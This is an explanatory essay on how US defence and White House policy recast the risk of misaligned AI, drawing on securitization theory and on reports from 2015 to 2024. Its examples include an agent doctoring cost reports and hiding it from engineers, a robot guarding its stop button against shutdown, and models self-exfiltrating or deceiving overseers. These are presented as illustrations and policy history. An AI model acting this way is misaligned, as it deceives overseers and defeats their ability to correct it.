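# How the risk of misaligned AI became a national security and party-political issue

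## What alignment risk is, and what it means to treat something as a security issue

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues goals they did not intend. Some researchers fear that a capable enough misaligned system could do enormous harm and avoid being corrected. Until about 2015 this fear was mostly confined to a small research community, but it has since reached defence reports, congressional hearings, party programmes and election campaigns. The officials and politicians who took it up often recast it as a different worry, such as a foreign rival, a weapon, a cyberattack or a politically biased chatbot. Understanding that change requires some distinctions from AI research and a theory from international relations about what happens to a problem once people in authority treat it as a matter of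 security.

### Misalignment, misuse and mistakes

Suppose a company puts an AI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, in charge of its servers and tells it to cut costs. If an employee with a grudge told the agent to wipe the company's records, that would be misuse, which means a person or state deliberately using AI to do harm. If the agent switched off a server that looked idle because it had no information that the server held the only backup, that would be an ordinary malfunction. Now suppose training rewarded the agent whenever its cost reports looked good. It may have learned to produce good-looking reports, so it doctors the figures and hides this from the engineers who check. This is misalignment, because nobody told the agent to doctor the figures and it was not acting on wrong information.

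In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sort harms in much this way. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They classify harms by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse the user is the adversary, and in misalignment the AI is. Mistakes have no adversary, and the researchers expect standard safety engineering, such as testing, to deal with most of them. They set aside a fourth group, structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organizations and systems and which no change to any single one would have prevented.

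Their definition of misalignment is narrower than the one above because they require that the system "knowingly" cause harm against the developer's intent. However, they define "knowingly" very broadly, to include an instinctive bias or a sincere belief, acquired in training, that some harmful act is good. They also admit that the groups overlap. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help smuggle out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which would be both misalignment and misuse.

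The difference that matters most for politics is where the threat comes from. A misuser is a hacker, a terrorist or a hostile state, and the remedy is to keep them away from dangerous capabilities by guarding the weights against theft, vetting users and watching for abuse. Governments have long experience with this kind of work. Misalignment can arise in a country's own systems without any hostile person being involved, so keeping foreign spies out of its data centres does nothing to prevent it. Shah and colleagues propose a defence that starts with better oversight and training, then borrows from computer security by treating the AI as an "untrusted insider" whose access and actions need limits. Security methods therefore have a place in alignment work, but the assumption that the danger comes from an outside enemy does not carry over.

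The two remedies can even conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic and that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that does what people want will also do what bad people want. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more dangerous. Alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, they believe, but they put much of their hope in good governance. If they are right, policymakers who group both dangers together as "AI threats" cannot assume that reducing one will reduce the other.

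### Loss of control

Misalignment is a property of an AI system. It can lead to loss of control, which means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down the system. Engineers who spot the doctored cost reports and retrain the agent have found misalignment but kept control. They would have lost control if the agent had first copied itself to machines they could not reach.

Official definitions agree on that much but differ on how severe a loss of control must be to count. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists misalignment among the possible sources, along with deception and self-replication. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition in the *International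 AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, which requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it limits the term to catastrophic cases, but notes that even a permanent loss of control need not mean extinction. An agent that runs out of control for two days before its owner stops it might count under the European wording but probably not under the Report's.

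The definition of "loss of control" matters because lawmakers have started to attach duties to the term. California's Senate Bill 53 includes it among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most capable models should identify and report. Yet *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which describes that law, found no clear, shared definition in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries.

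The *International AI Safety Report 2026* places loss of control under "malfunctions", separate from "malicious use", so a system that conceals what it is doing falls into the same category as one that is merely unreliable. As of February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. They also called alignment an open scientific problem and pointed to growing experimental evidence that models can tell a test from real use. They thought the evidence was too limited to show whether such tendencies would lead to actual loss of control. Officials therefore have to prepare for a danger whose likelihood, nature and timing are all uncertain, and this gives the people who describe it a lot of room to shape how it is understood.

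### How an issue becomes a security issue

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of that kind of description in *Security* (1998). Scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School, after the peace research institute where it took shape. It starts from the idea that people make something a security issue by treating it as one. In his 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. A state's representative who says the word claims a special right to use whatever means will block the danger.

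Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies exceptional measures. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an explainer on a legal theory website, breaks down the process described in the 1998 book. A securitizing actor, usually someone with authority such as a minister, declares that something faces an existential threat. The thing under threat, called the referent object, is often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an animal species. The actor asks for exceptional measures, meaning steps outside the normal rules, up to the suspension of civil rights or the use of force. Until an audience accepts the claim, it is only a "securitizing move". The explainer gives the example of road accidents, which kill many more people each year than terrorist attacks. Most societies nevertheless accept the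 accidents as a given, while they have responded to terrorism with mass surveillance and war.

The theory's weakest part is its account of the audience. *'Securitization' revisited*, a scholarly review of the field, points out that the founders required only that a threat gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and did not explain how to measure resonance. Some researchers look for a change in policy instead, but policies change by degrees. Different audiences can also disagree. The review cites Paul Roe's work on the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to win over the public but still won the vote he needed in Parliament. Something similar could easily happen with AI, where a warning might convince a Senate committee but leave engineers and voters unconcerned.

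Later scholars doubted that securitization needs a dramatic announcement. Members of the Paris School, such as Didier Bigo, studied the daily work of police, border guards and intelligence officers, and concluded that their routines and tools securitize issues too. Tugba Basaran found that exceptional arrangements such as airport waiting zones often rest on ordinary laws. Thierry Balzacq traced how the European Union's information-exchange databases, once linked, helped turn some of their users into security professionals. On this view, an issue can become a security issue just because a security agency starts handling it with the tools it already has. This version of the theory probably suits AI better than the original, since a testing protocol or a purchasing rule can determine what counts as a danger without anybody declaring an emergency.

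An issue can be securitized whether or not the danger is real. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that securitization means only that somebody's portrayal of a threat has persuaded people. Most Americans accepted that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction ready for use, but he did not. Conversely, some critics of the Copenhagen School think climate change is so dangerous that governments ought to securitize it to mobilize the necessary resources. Wæver objected that the word "security" brings with it an image of threat and defence. That image gives the state an important role, which is "not always an improvement", and power holders can use the word to gain control over an issue.

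### Whose survival, and which logic

Wæver also held that the concept of security fundamentally refers to the state. That view fits misaligned AI poorly, because the people most worried about it think it endangers everyone. Buzan and Wæver later made room for such cases in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). Macrosecuritization is securitization in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state, such as all of humanity. Their school had earlier argued that this is hard to achieve, because states easily cast one another as threats, while anyone who speaks for a larger group has trouble finding an audience. This difficulty is relevant to Nathan Sears's later study of threats to humanity. National and global framings can coexist, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge, but competition between states tends to wreck the coordination that the global framing calls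 for.

One variable is who needs protection, and another is whether there is an enemy. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, a 2012 article on climate change, Olaf Corry distinguished securitization proper, which follows a threat logic and identifies an adversary to defeat, from the politics of risk, which follows a risk logic and identifies conditions to manage. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 American texts on AI with a scheme adapted from *Understanding variation in national climate change adaptation*, by Rhinard, Morsut and colleagues (2024). The table condenses the scheme and adds a row of invented examples.

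| | Threat logic | Risk logic | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something whose survival is at stake | Conditions that could lead to harm | A matter that government can measure and adjust |
| What should happen | Defence against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The most benefit, weighed against other goods |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and unconstrained action | Precautions and safety margins | Trade-offs |
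| How it might sound for AI | "A hostile state will get there first" | "Developers cannot yet verify what a model will do" | "Testing rules should not ruin small firms" |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer risk logic to threat logic because they think it allows lasting responses that countries can share, and they would like AI to return to conventional policymaking where possible. Barquet, Morsut and colleagues (2024) are much less comfortable with risk logic. In *Variations of riskification*, they argue that portraying danger as constant and everyday can also justify wide controls over a population, and that technical experts may run those controls far from public view. They treat the columns as points on a scale, with many mixtures in between.

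### Absorption, and five questions to ask

When a security institution takes up a concern, it can keep the concern's vocabulary but replace its adversary, remedies and decision-makers with those of another framework. We can call this absorption. For example, a defence paper might still use the phrase "loss of control" while treating a foreign power as the enemy, faster procurement as the remedy and generals as the decision-makers.

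*‘Securitization’ revisited* describes a precedent. Bigo found that security professionals had grouped migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking together, after which officials handled all of them as security problems and overlooked factors such as social inequality. The review argues that making such links is never neutral and can hide other causes, though it does not treat the links as false.

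Five questions help to detect absorption in any strategy, bill or speech:

1. What needs protection?
2. What is the danger?
3. What remedy follows?
4. Who decides?
5. What has dropped out?

Flood planning is a good test case because it has nothing to do with AI and Barquet and colleagues have documented it closely. They studied how Dordrecht in the Netherlands, Halmstad in Sweden, and Stavanger and Bergen in Norway adapt to climate change, using local documents and interviews, and checked their findings in a workshop. The towns themselves are what need protection. In Stavanger, the crowded, built-up areas are especially exposed, mainly because rain cannot soak through hard surfaces. The danger is flooding from storm surges, cloudbursts, rising seas and swollen rivers. The remedy is largely measuring, modelling and monitoring. Officials and technical specialists make the decisions. Dordrecht's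 municipality shares the work with a province, a water authority and a safety region, and outside consultancies supplied three of the nine Stavanger documents the researchers read.

On the fifth question, the wider meaning of climate change for society dropped out, along with any great urgency and the more transformative responses. The towns were right about the flood risk, but Barquet and colleagues conclude that this style of planning took the politics out of the problem and may hinder the innovative strategies it requires. The case meets about two-thirds of the definition of absorption above, because the remedies and the decision-makers came from risk management but there was no adversary. AI has several possible adversaries, including rival states, terrorists, technology companies and domestic political opponents.

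When the opponents are domestic, the process to watch for is partisan sorting, in which people's positions on an issue come to line up with the party they support. Polarization, by contrast, means that positions move further apart. Sorting can happen without any change in the number of people worried about the issue.

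## How defence and White House reports first handled the concern, 2015 to 2021

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from new technology, published an open letter on research priorities for AI. The letter urged researchers to make AI systems robust and beneficial as well as more capable, and its signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. That July the institute released a second letter, which called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The first letter bore on alignment, the problem of machines pursuing the wrong goals, while the second dealt with armies deliberately using machines to kill.

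Between 2015 and 2021, American officials and their advisers addressed the risk of misaligned AI in three reports. Each time, they postponed the long-term problem and treated the rest as something their institutions already knew how to handle, such as reliability, testing or trust.

### The White House postpones the problem

In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy announced a series of workshops on AI, including one on safety and control, and it later asked the public for comments. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces a sample of the replies. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies alignment.)

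The Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, listed four topics that were ready for funding. One was "interruptibility", or how to avoid giving an algorithm an incentive to resist human interference. Suppose engineers reward a warehouse robot for every box it moves, and press a stop button whenever it blocks a fire exit. Each stop reduces the robot's reward. It may learn to stay clear of the exit, as the engineers want, or to keep people away from the button, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

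Other respondents thought such worries were premature or confused. The US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become sentient, and said the real issue was how people might use AI harmfully. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, wanted officials to avoid alarming language about a risk that nobody had quantified. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, supported funding for a new discipline of AI safety engineering. But he also held that loss of control of AI was "no different" from loss of control of other autonomous systems. The society was therefore treating loss of control as an ordinary engineering problem before any official did.

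The White House published its conclusions in October 2016 as *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, written by a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy. The committee agreed with what it called the private-sector consensus that general AI was at least decades away. It wrote that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

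The committee's argument was better than that phrase suggests. It held that the right policies for the near and medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. Government should deal with the security, privacy and safety risks it could already see, and fund research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. If that is right, officials do not need to decide who is correct about superintelligence. The argument is weaker for work that is useful only if the fears are justified, such as research on machines clever enough to plan around a stop button. The committee's support for long-term research covered such work, so a lot depended on whether anyone would fund it.

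The committee also wanted the government to watch for signs that general AI was coming. Researchers had suggested several, including a housecleaning robot as capable as a person and a method for applying what a system learns in one area to many others. The committee cited a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. That was 24 years off, which fits "at least decades" but is a short time for a field that barely existed. Barack Obama took a similar line in an interview with *Wired*. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term threats, though he saw "some prudence" in setting benchmarks for general intelligence.

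A companion document, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), dealt with the research money. One of its seven strategies concerned safety and security. Jason Matheny, then director of the intelligence agencies' research arm, co-chaired the task force that wrote it. The plan drew on the alignment literature, citing the research priorities from the 2015 letter and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere. It also named "goal misspecification" as a source of danger. The term, which is very close in meaning to misalignment, refers to a difference between the goals programmed into a system and those the programmer intended.

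Most of the safety strategy, however, dealt with explaining what systems do, earning users' trust, checking systems against specifications and protecting them from attack. "Long-term AI safety and value-alignment" got two sentences at the end, in a plan of about forty pages. They were good sentences. The task force warned that AI systems might eventually rewrite their own software, and asked for research on four things:

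- monitoring systems for consistency with their designers' original goals
- confining them during evaluation
- inferring what users value
- building values that provably resist self-modification

The section on trust also touched on loss of control, without using the term. The task force observed that the complex systems people trust, such as the manual controls of a vehicle, tend to be "recoverable", meaning the user can take back control when desired. But a car does not learn to prevent its driver from doing so. By making this comparison, the task force treated loss of control as a matter of good interfaces and operator training rather than of what a machine might be motivated to do.

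By the five questions in the previous section, the plan's diagnosis was fairly mild. The public and its share of AI's benefits needed protection, the danger was unreliable or opaque systems, and the remedy was research. Each agency would set its own research agenda within its own budget, so there was no assurance that anyone would work on what the two sentences described. The remedies and decision-makers had changed, but there was still no adversary.

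### JASON and the "ilities"

The Defense Department commissioned a study from JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, mostly on defence. In the request, reprinted in JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), defence officials complained that intelligent robots worked well in narrow, structured settings but poorly in the open, uncertain ones the military cares about. To fix this, they wrote, "we must develop the science base" for AGI, and they asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened. The officials saw AGI as a capability they lacked and hardly considered whether it might be dangerous.

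JASON's answer on the breakthroughs was "generally speaking, no". The scientists discussed the alignment concern mainly in their introduction, in a passage on the public's growing suspicion of AI. One paragraph there covers Hollywood robots, armed drones and the January 2015 letter. They wrote that claims of existential threats seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists, and that AGI's visibility was disproportionate to its size or success.

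JASON had three main reasons for doubting the claims. First, they came from dire predictions about AGI, a small research area, and did not match where AI research was moving fastest. Second, recent progress had come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which JASON expected to affect AGI only modestly. Third, a panel of prominent AI researchers convened by Stanford had recently concluded that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals of its own.

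JASON also had a good historical argument. In 1997 a *New York Times* article predicted that a computer victory over a human Go champion would show AI becoming "as good as the real thing". Google's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 using neural networks, reinforcement learning and a great deal of search, without any breakthrough in general cognition. People had mistaken a narrow success for progress towards general intelligence before, so it was reasonable to be sceptical of the next claim.

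To calm the public, JASON distinguished two meanings of "autonomy". A human being, or an AGI, has freedom of will and sets its own goals. A military drone is autonomous only in the sense of "automatic", because it follows rules, perhaps complicated ones, in response to its sensors. JASON thought the Pentagon's talk of "autonomous weapons" encouraged people to confuse the two. That is fair, but the two categories leave out systems like the warehouse robot, which neither chose its goal nor follows a rule to guard the button. The Oxford institute's submission concerned this sort of system, one that pursues an assigned objective in a way that leads it to resist correction.

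JASON did worry about the "ilities", an engineers' nickname for properties such as reliability, maintainability, accountability and verifiability. Deep learning was weak on them, and JASON thought the reason was fundamental. A deep network approximates a function in a space with millions of dimensions, and the function's shape is so intricate that engineers have very little intuition about how the network will fail. JASON therefore recommended that the Pentagon help to build a discipline of AI engineering. It said that testers should go beyond the stated requirements and probe for weaknesses outside the range of expected behaviour, and that research on AGI should be "modest". The Pentagon's later assurance standards belong to the same tradition.

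The concern was now that a system would break in the field and put military missions at risk. The remedy was better engineering and testing, overseen by knowledgeable programme officers. The concern no longer included systems that work very reliably towards the wrong objective.

One passage in the study goes against its main forecast. JASON reproduced a photograph of a street accordionist and asked whether a passer-by would put money in the tip bag. No machine at the time could discuss that question. But the scientists saw no "clear, bright line" between what deep learning could already do and what seemed to need general intelligence, and thought a machine might manage the latter with a large enough dataset. This guess held up much better than the main forecast, since today's general-purpose models are deep neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data.

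### The National Security Commission and its seventh chapter

Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) through a defence bill in 2018. Its legal mandate was to recommend ways to "advance the development" of AI for national security and defence, according to NSCAI's *The Final Report*. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. The fifteen commissioners included Matheny and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had co-written one of the articles on AI fears that the 2016 research plan cited. At least one commissioner, then, already knew of the alignment problem.

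The NSCAI's final report, published in March 2021, ran to more than 700 pages and reportedly included a call for research on value alignment, on page 36 of the introductory chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Context*. Some readers concerned with AI safety welcomed this as one of the first such calls from a leading government, although the White House plan had made one more than four years earlier. The commissioners seem to have added it late, since the section on more general AI in the draft they circulated in January 2021 contains no such call. That section describes breakthroughs as "decades away and in no way guaranteed", but adds that the United States "should not shy away" from working towards them. The second point is a mild forerunner of another congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

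The call carried little weight in the rest of the report. Eight of the sixteen chapters come under the heading "Winning the Technology Competition", and none of the Commission's one-line chapter summaries mentions alignment or AGI. The commissioners wrote that the United States "must win the AI competition" with China, in a passage quoted by The Washington Times (2021). They wanted to double federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion, and to spend $35 billion on making semiconductors at home. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, they called a $40 billion investment in AI research a "modest down payment". FedScoop's headline, *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast*, fairly reflects how the defence press understood the message.

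NSCAI came closest to discussing the alignment problem in chapter 7, on "justified confidence". A safety researcher would support much of the *Chapter 7* summary. It acknowledges that AI systems are brittle, that the limits of their competence are hard to identify, and that traditional testing cannot provide the necessary assurance. It calls for more research on robustness and interpretability, a new approach to testing, architectures that limit the damage when a component fails, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every agency critical to national security.

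The commissioners' main reason for all this was adoption. They warned that leaders and operators will reject AI systems that often fail or behave unpredictably, and that Congress "will not fund them". They treated safety as a condition for fielding AI quickly, an argument that holds only while the two don't conflict. The chapter also asked when people and machines "should pass control between each other", but treated this as a matter of good teamwork and did not list among its challenges the possibility that a machine might keep control when people try to take it back.

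By now China was the adversary, and the report treated its ambition to lead in AI as the main danger to American power and open society. The remedies were money, talent, chips and faster deployment, and the White House and the armed services would make the decisions. Chapter 7 followed a risk logic, but most of the report followed a threat logic. The phrase "value alignment" remained, although the report's priorities came from elsewhere. This is a fairly clear case of absorption, at least for that phrase.

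### What the safety organizations asked for

In September 2020 the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley and the Future of Life Institute tried to influence the Commission's recommendations with a joint submission, the Future of Life Institute's *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020). They argued that American thinking about AI could not focus solely on competition between great powers. The table compares some of their requests with the Commission's nearest recommendations.

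| Request, September 2020 | Nearest recommendation, March 2021 |
|---|---|
| More federal money for AI safety and ethics research | More federal research on security, robustness and interpretability |
| An expert body on AI ethics that briefs the government twice a year | A standing body of experts in the National AI Initiative Office |
| Military testing that accounts for rare, catastrophic failures, with outside review | Continuous testing, aggressive stress tests and new test ranges |
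| Talks on AI safety with rivals as well as allies | Talks with China and Russia on accidental escalation by military AI |
| National Security Council staff to coordinate AI policy, with attention to threats such as pandemics | A White House council on technological competitiveness, led by the vice president |

The first two requests came through almost unchanged, but it is hard to give the three organizations much credit, because the Commission itself had proposed the expert body in March 2020 and the organizations had only asked for it to meet more often. Requests further down the table changed more. Talks about AI safety in general became talks about preventing an accidental war, and a post meant to broaden the idea of national security became a council for winning a competition.

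The Commission and the three organizations disagreed about testing. In its 2019 interim report, the Commission had acknowledged a tension between fielding AI quickly and making sure it works safely, and had warned against letting technical hurdles become "excuses for inaction". The three organizations replied that the Pentagon should allow expedited reviews only in highly specific and atypical circumstances. They also wanted incentives to reward people who found flaws and hold accountable those who undermined safety. The Commission's summary of chapter 7 mentions catching flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters", but does not list rare catastrophes among the testing priorities.

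In their submission, the safety organizations mentioned misalignment once, in a list of reasons why complex systems fail, alongside malfunctions and interactions with other systems. They also recommended giving AGI particular attention in intelligence forecasts because of its "tremendous risk and uncertainty". Nothing in the fifteen pages concerned a system that resists correction, even though one of the three organizations was a leading centre for alignment research. Presumably they judged that defence officials would listen to arguments about testing and escalation and ignore the rest. They may well have been right, but it means the concern had already been partly recast in terms of testing and escalation before it reached the Commission.

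### Was the translation a mistake?

On the evidence of 2016 and 2017, there is a strong case that officials handled the concern sensibly. No existing system could do what the alignment researchers feared, and most AI scientists doubted that one soon would. Sven Koenig, who wrote to the White House for a computing society's AI group, warned that exaggerated beliefs about AI lead people first to use the systems carelessly and then to turn against the whole field. A government that declared an emergency would have had no remedy to offer, since the technical problem was unsolved. Much of the work that officials did support was useful whether or not the alignment researchers were right, because engineers need to understand what a network is doing whether they fear a hidden goal or a faulty sensor. Categories like reliability also had offices, staff and budgets, which "value alignment" did not.

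One objection is that a reliability test checks whether a system performs as intended only under conditions the testers specify. Such a test catches a robot that drops boxes, but it may well miss one that has learned to guard its stop button, especially if the test gives the robot no chance to do so or if the robot behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. In his 2016 submission, Andrew Critch of MIRI made the related argument that powerful AI systems might find "creative" ways around their makers' constraints, so developers needed the habits of computer security, where people spend much of their time trying to break their own defences. The three reports treated security as a serious concern, but they dealt mostly with attackers outside the system.

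The second objection is that postponing a problem makes sense only if somebody revises the date when the evidence changes. In October 2016 the White House committee put general AI at least decades away, and in January 2021 the Commission's draft still put breakthroughs in general AI decades away. Yet the same draft observes that five years earlier few people would have predicted the recent advances in language, which had produced systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a person's. The commissioners kept the forecast despite noting this surprise, and ChatGPT came out less than two years later.

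The first objection is weaker against the White House committee and JASON than against the Commission. In 2016 and 2017 the officials and scientists had little to test, and the committee at least asked for research and for someone to watch the milestones. By 2021 the Commission had better evidence, could recommend a much larger budget and had two members who knew the literature, but it still left resistance to correction out of the chapter where it most obviously belonged.

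## How loss of control was grouped with weapons and cyberattacks

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, loss of control began to appear regularly in American policy documents. Officials usually listed it alongside biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. Each of those other dangers already had an agency with staff working on it full time, but loss of control did not. When officials turned the lists into instructions, they set most of the deadlines, studies and tests for the dangers that had an agency.

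### Two hearings and a one-sentence statement

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted him as calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs" and asked him what his biggest nightmare was, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

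Altman talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4, his company's latest model, as "a tool, not a creature". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear and that it probably wasn't unemployment. When Blumenthal let him respond, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways. He did not explain misalignment in either answer.

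Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses for specific rules, telling them to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use AI, intentionally or not, to kill everyone. Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models, independent audits, and safety standards based on "dangerous capability evaluations". As an example, he suggested testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", which means copying itself and moving its own weights off its developer's computers without permission. He therefore presented loss of control as a capability a model might have, while answering a question about dangerous people.

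Several senators used nuclear comparisons. Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. Lindsey Graham said that building a nuclear power plant requires a licence from a commission, and Altman agreed that AI developers should need one for their work. Graham's comparison suits misalignment better than Hawley's, because a nuclear regulator deals largely with accidents at plants whose owners mean no harm. Altman also cited the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global rules. Christina Montgomery of IBM was less keen on a new agency and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI through existing regulators.

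Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman among the signatories, with the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and professors from Chinese universities. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble explaining that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a short statement might help.

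The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war by the scale of the harm and leaves out how the harm would happen. A scientist who feared misaligned AI and one who feared terrorists with an engineered virus could both sign it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had both kinds of danger in mind. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported that his list of pathways to disaster included people using AI to make biological weapons. In the Center's press release, Hendrycks said that countries had managed to cooperate against nuclear war, and he asked for the same level of effort on AI. The statement's wording probably helped it attract so many signatories, but it gave officials no reason to treat misalignment differently from misuse.

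Blumenthal's subcommittee heard a fuller account on 25 July 2023 from Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Russell asked for a mandatory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or replicate themselves. Amodei sorted the risks by how soon they might arrive and classed AI systems that threaten humanity as a long-term risk. He spent most of his time on biological weapons, where he thought AI might give serious help within two or three years. His evidence came from months of tests that Anthropic had run on its models with biosecurity experts. Nobody had comparable results on loss of control, so biology naturally took priority.

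### The third example in a definition

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The official text, the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes a definition of a "dual-use foundation model". This is a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The drafters gave three examples:

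- making it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- allowing "the evasion of human control or oversight" by deceiving people or hiding what is going on

The third example describes the concern more plainly than anything in the National Security Commission's chapter on trustworthy systems. But it fits the definition poorly, because an AI that deceives its overseers is not necessarily performing a task that anyone gave it. The drafters added that a model still counts if its developer has installed safeguards to stop "users from taking advantage of the relevant unsafe capabilities", so they evidently had a malicious human user in mind. In a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023), Paul Scharre explained that this sentence was included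 because a few hundred dollars of extra training can remove the safeguards. He described all three examples as potential national security risks.

One duty did touch on loss of control. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence, to make developers tell the government about their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. The interim rule covered any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote guidance, a company also had to hand over the results of any tests it had run on biological weapons, software exploits, the use of software to influence events, and "the possibility for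 self-replication or propagation". The list did not include the deception mentioned in the definition, and a company that had never tested for self-replication had no results on it to hand over.

The order's section on safety and security has one subsection on chemical and biological weapons and another on critical infrastructure and cybersecurity. Each gives named officials a series of tasks with deadlines. The evasion of human control has no such subsection. It is also missing from the opening statement of policy, which lists the "most pressing security risks" as biotechnology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and "other national security dangers".

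The drafters had some excuse, because the Department of Homeland Security already had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction, and in 2023 nobody in government had a good test for deception. They also defined red-teaming broadly enough to include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", so the guidance could have covered loss of control if its writers had chosen to.

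### A report that gave it equal weight

In *Defense in Depth*, published in March 2024, Edouard Harris, Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall of the consultancy Gladstone AI named weaponization and loss of control as the two main dangers from advanced AI. They expected loss of control to result from a failure to align AGI. They recommended a new federal agency, licences for training models above certain levels of computing power, tighter control of chips and more money for alignment research.

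The State Department had commissioned the report in 2022, through the bureau that tries to stop the spread of weapons. That may be why so many of the remedies resemble arms control. They were the strictest measures against loss of control yet proposed in a document paid for by the US government. But the report carried a disclaimer that it did not represent the government's views, and no official had to act on it.

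### Who tests for what

Biden's order had also called for a memorandum on AI and national security, which he issued on 24 October 2024. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) named four risks for the AI Safety Institute, a new testing office in the Commerce Department, to examine in frontier models, the most capable models of the day. They were cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", the memorandum's term for loss of control. The testing was voluntary for developers. Within 180 days the institute was to try to test at least two models before their release and find out, among other things, whether they could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior". The phrase leaves unclear whether the malice would be a user's or the model's own.

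Responsibility for the other three dangers, and for nuclear weapons, also went to agencies with more money, secret information and experience. The table compares the main tasks in the order and the memorandum.

| Danger | Order, October 2023 | Memorandum, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Homeland Security to assess the risk within 180 days; a National Academies study of biosecurity; a screening framework for sellers of synthetic DNA | A plan for classified tests within 210 days; an Energy Department pilot project within 270 |
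| Nuclear weapons | Energy Department to plan its own tests within 270 days | Energy Department to test a model within 30 days of receiving it, and report to the president every year |
| Cyberattacks | Yearly risk assessments for critical infrastructure; pilot projects to find flaws in government software | National Security Agency to develop classified tests within 120 days |
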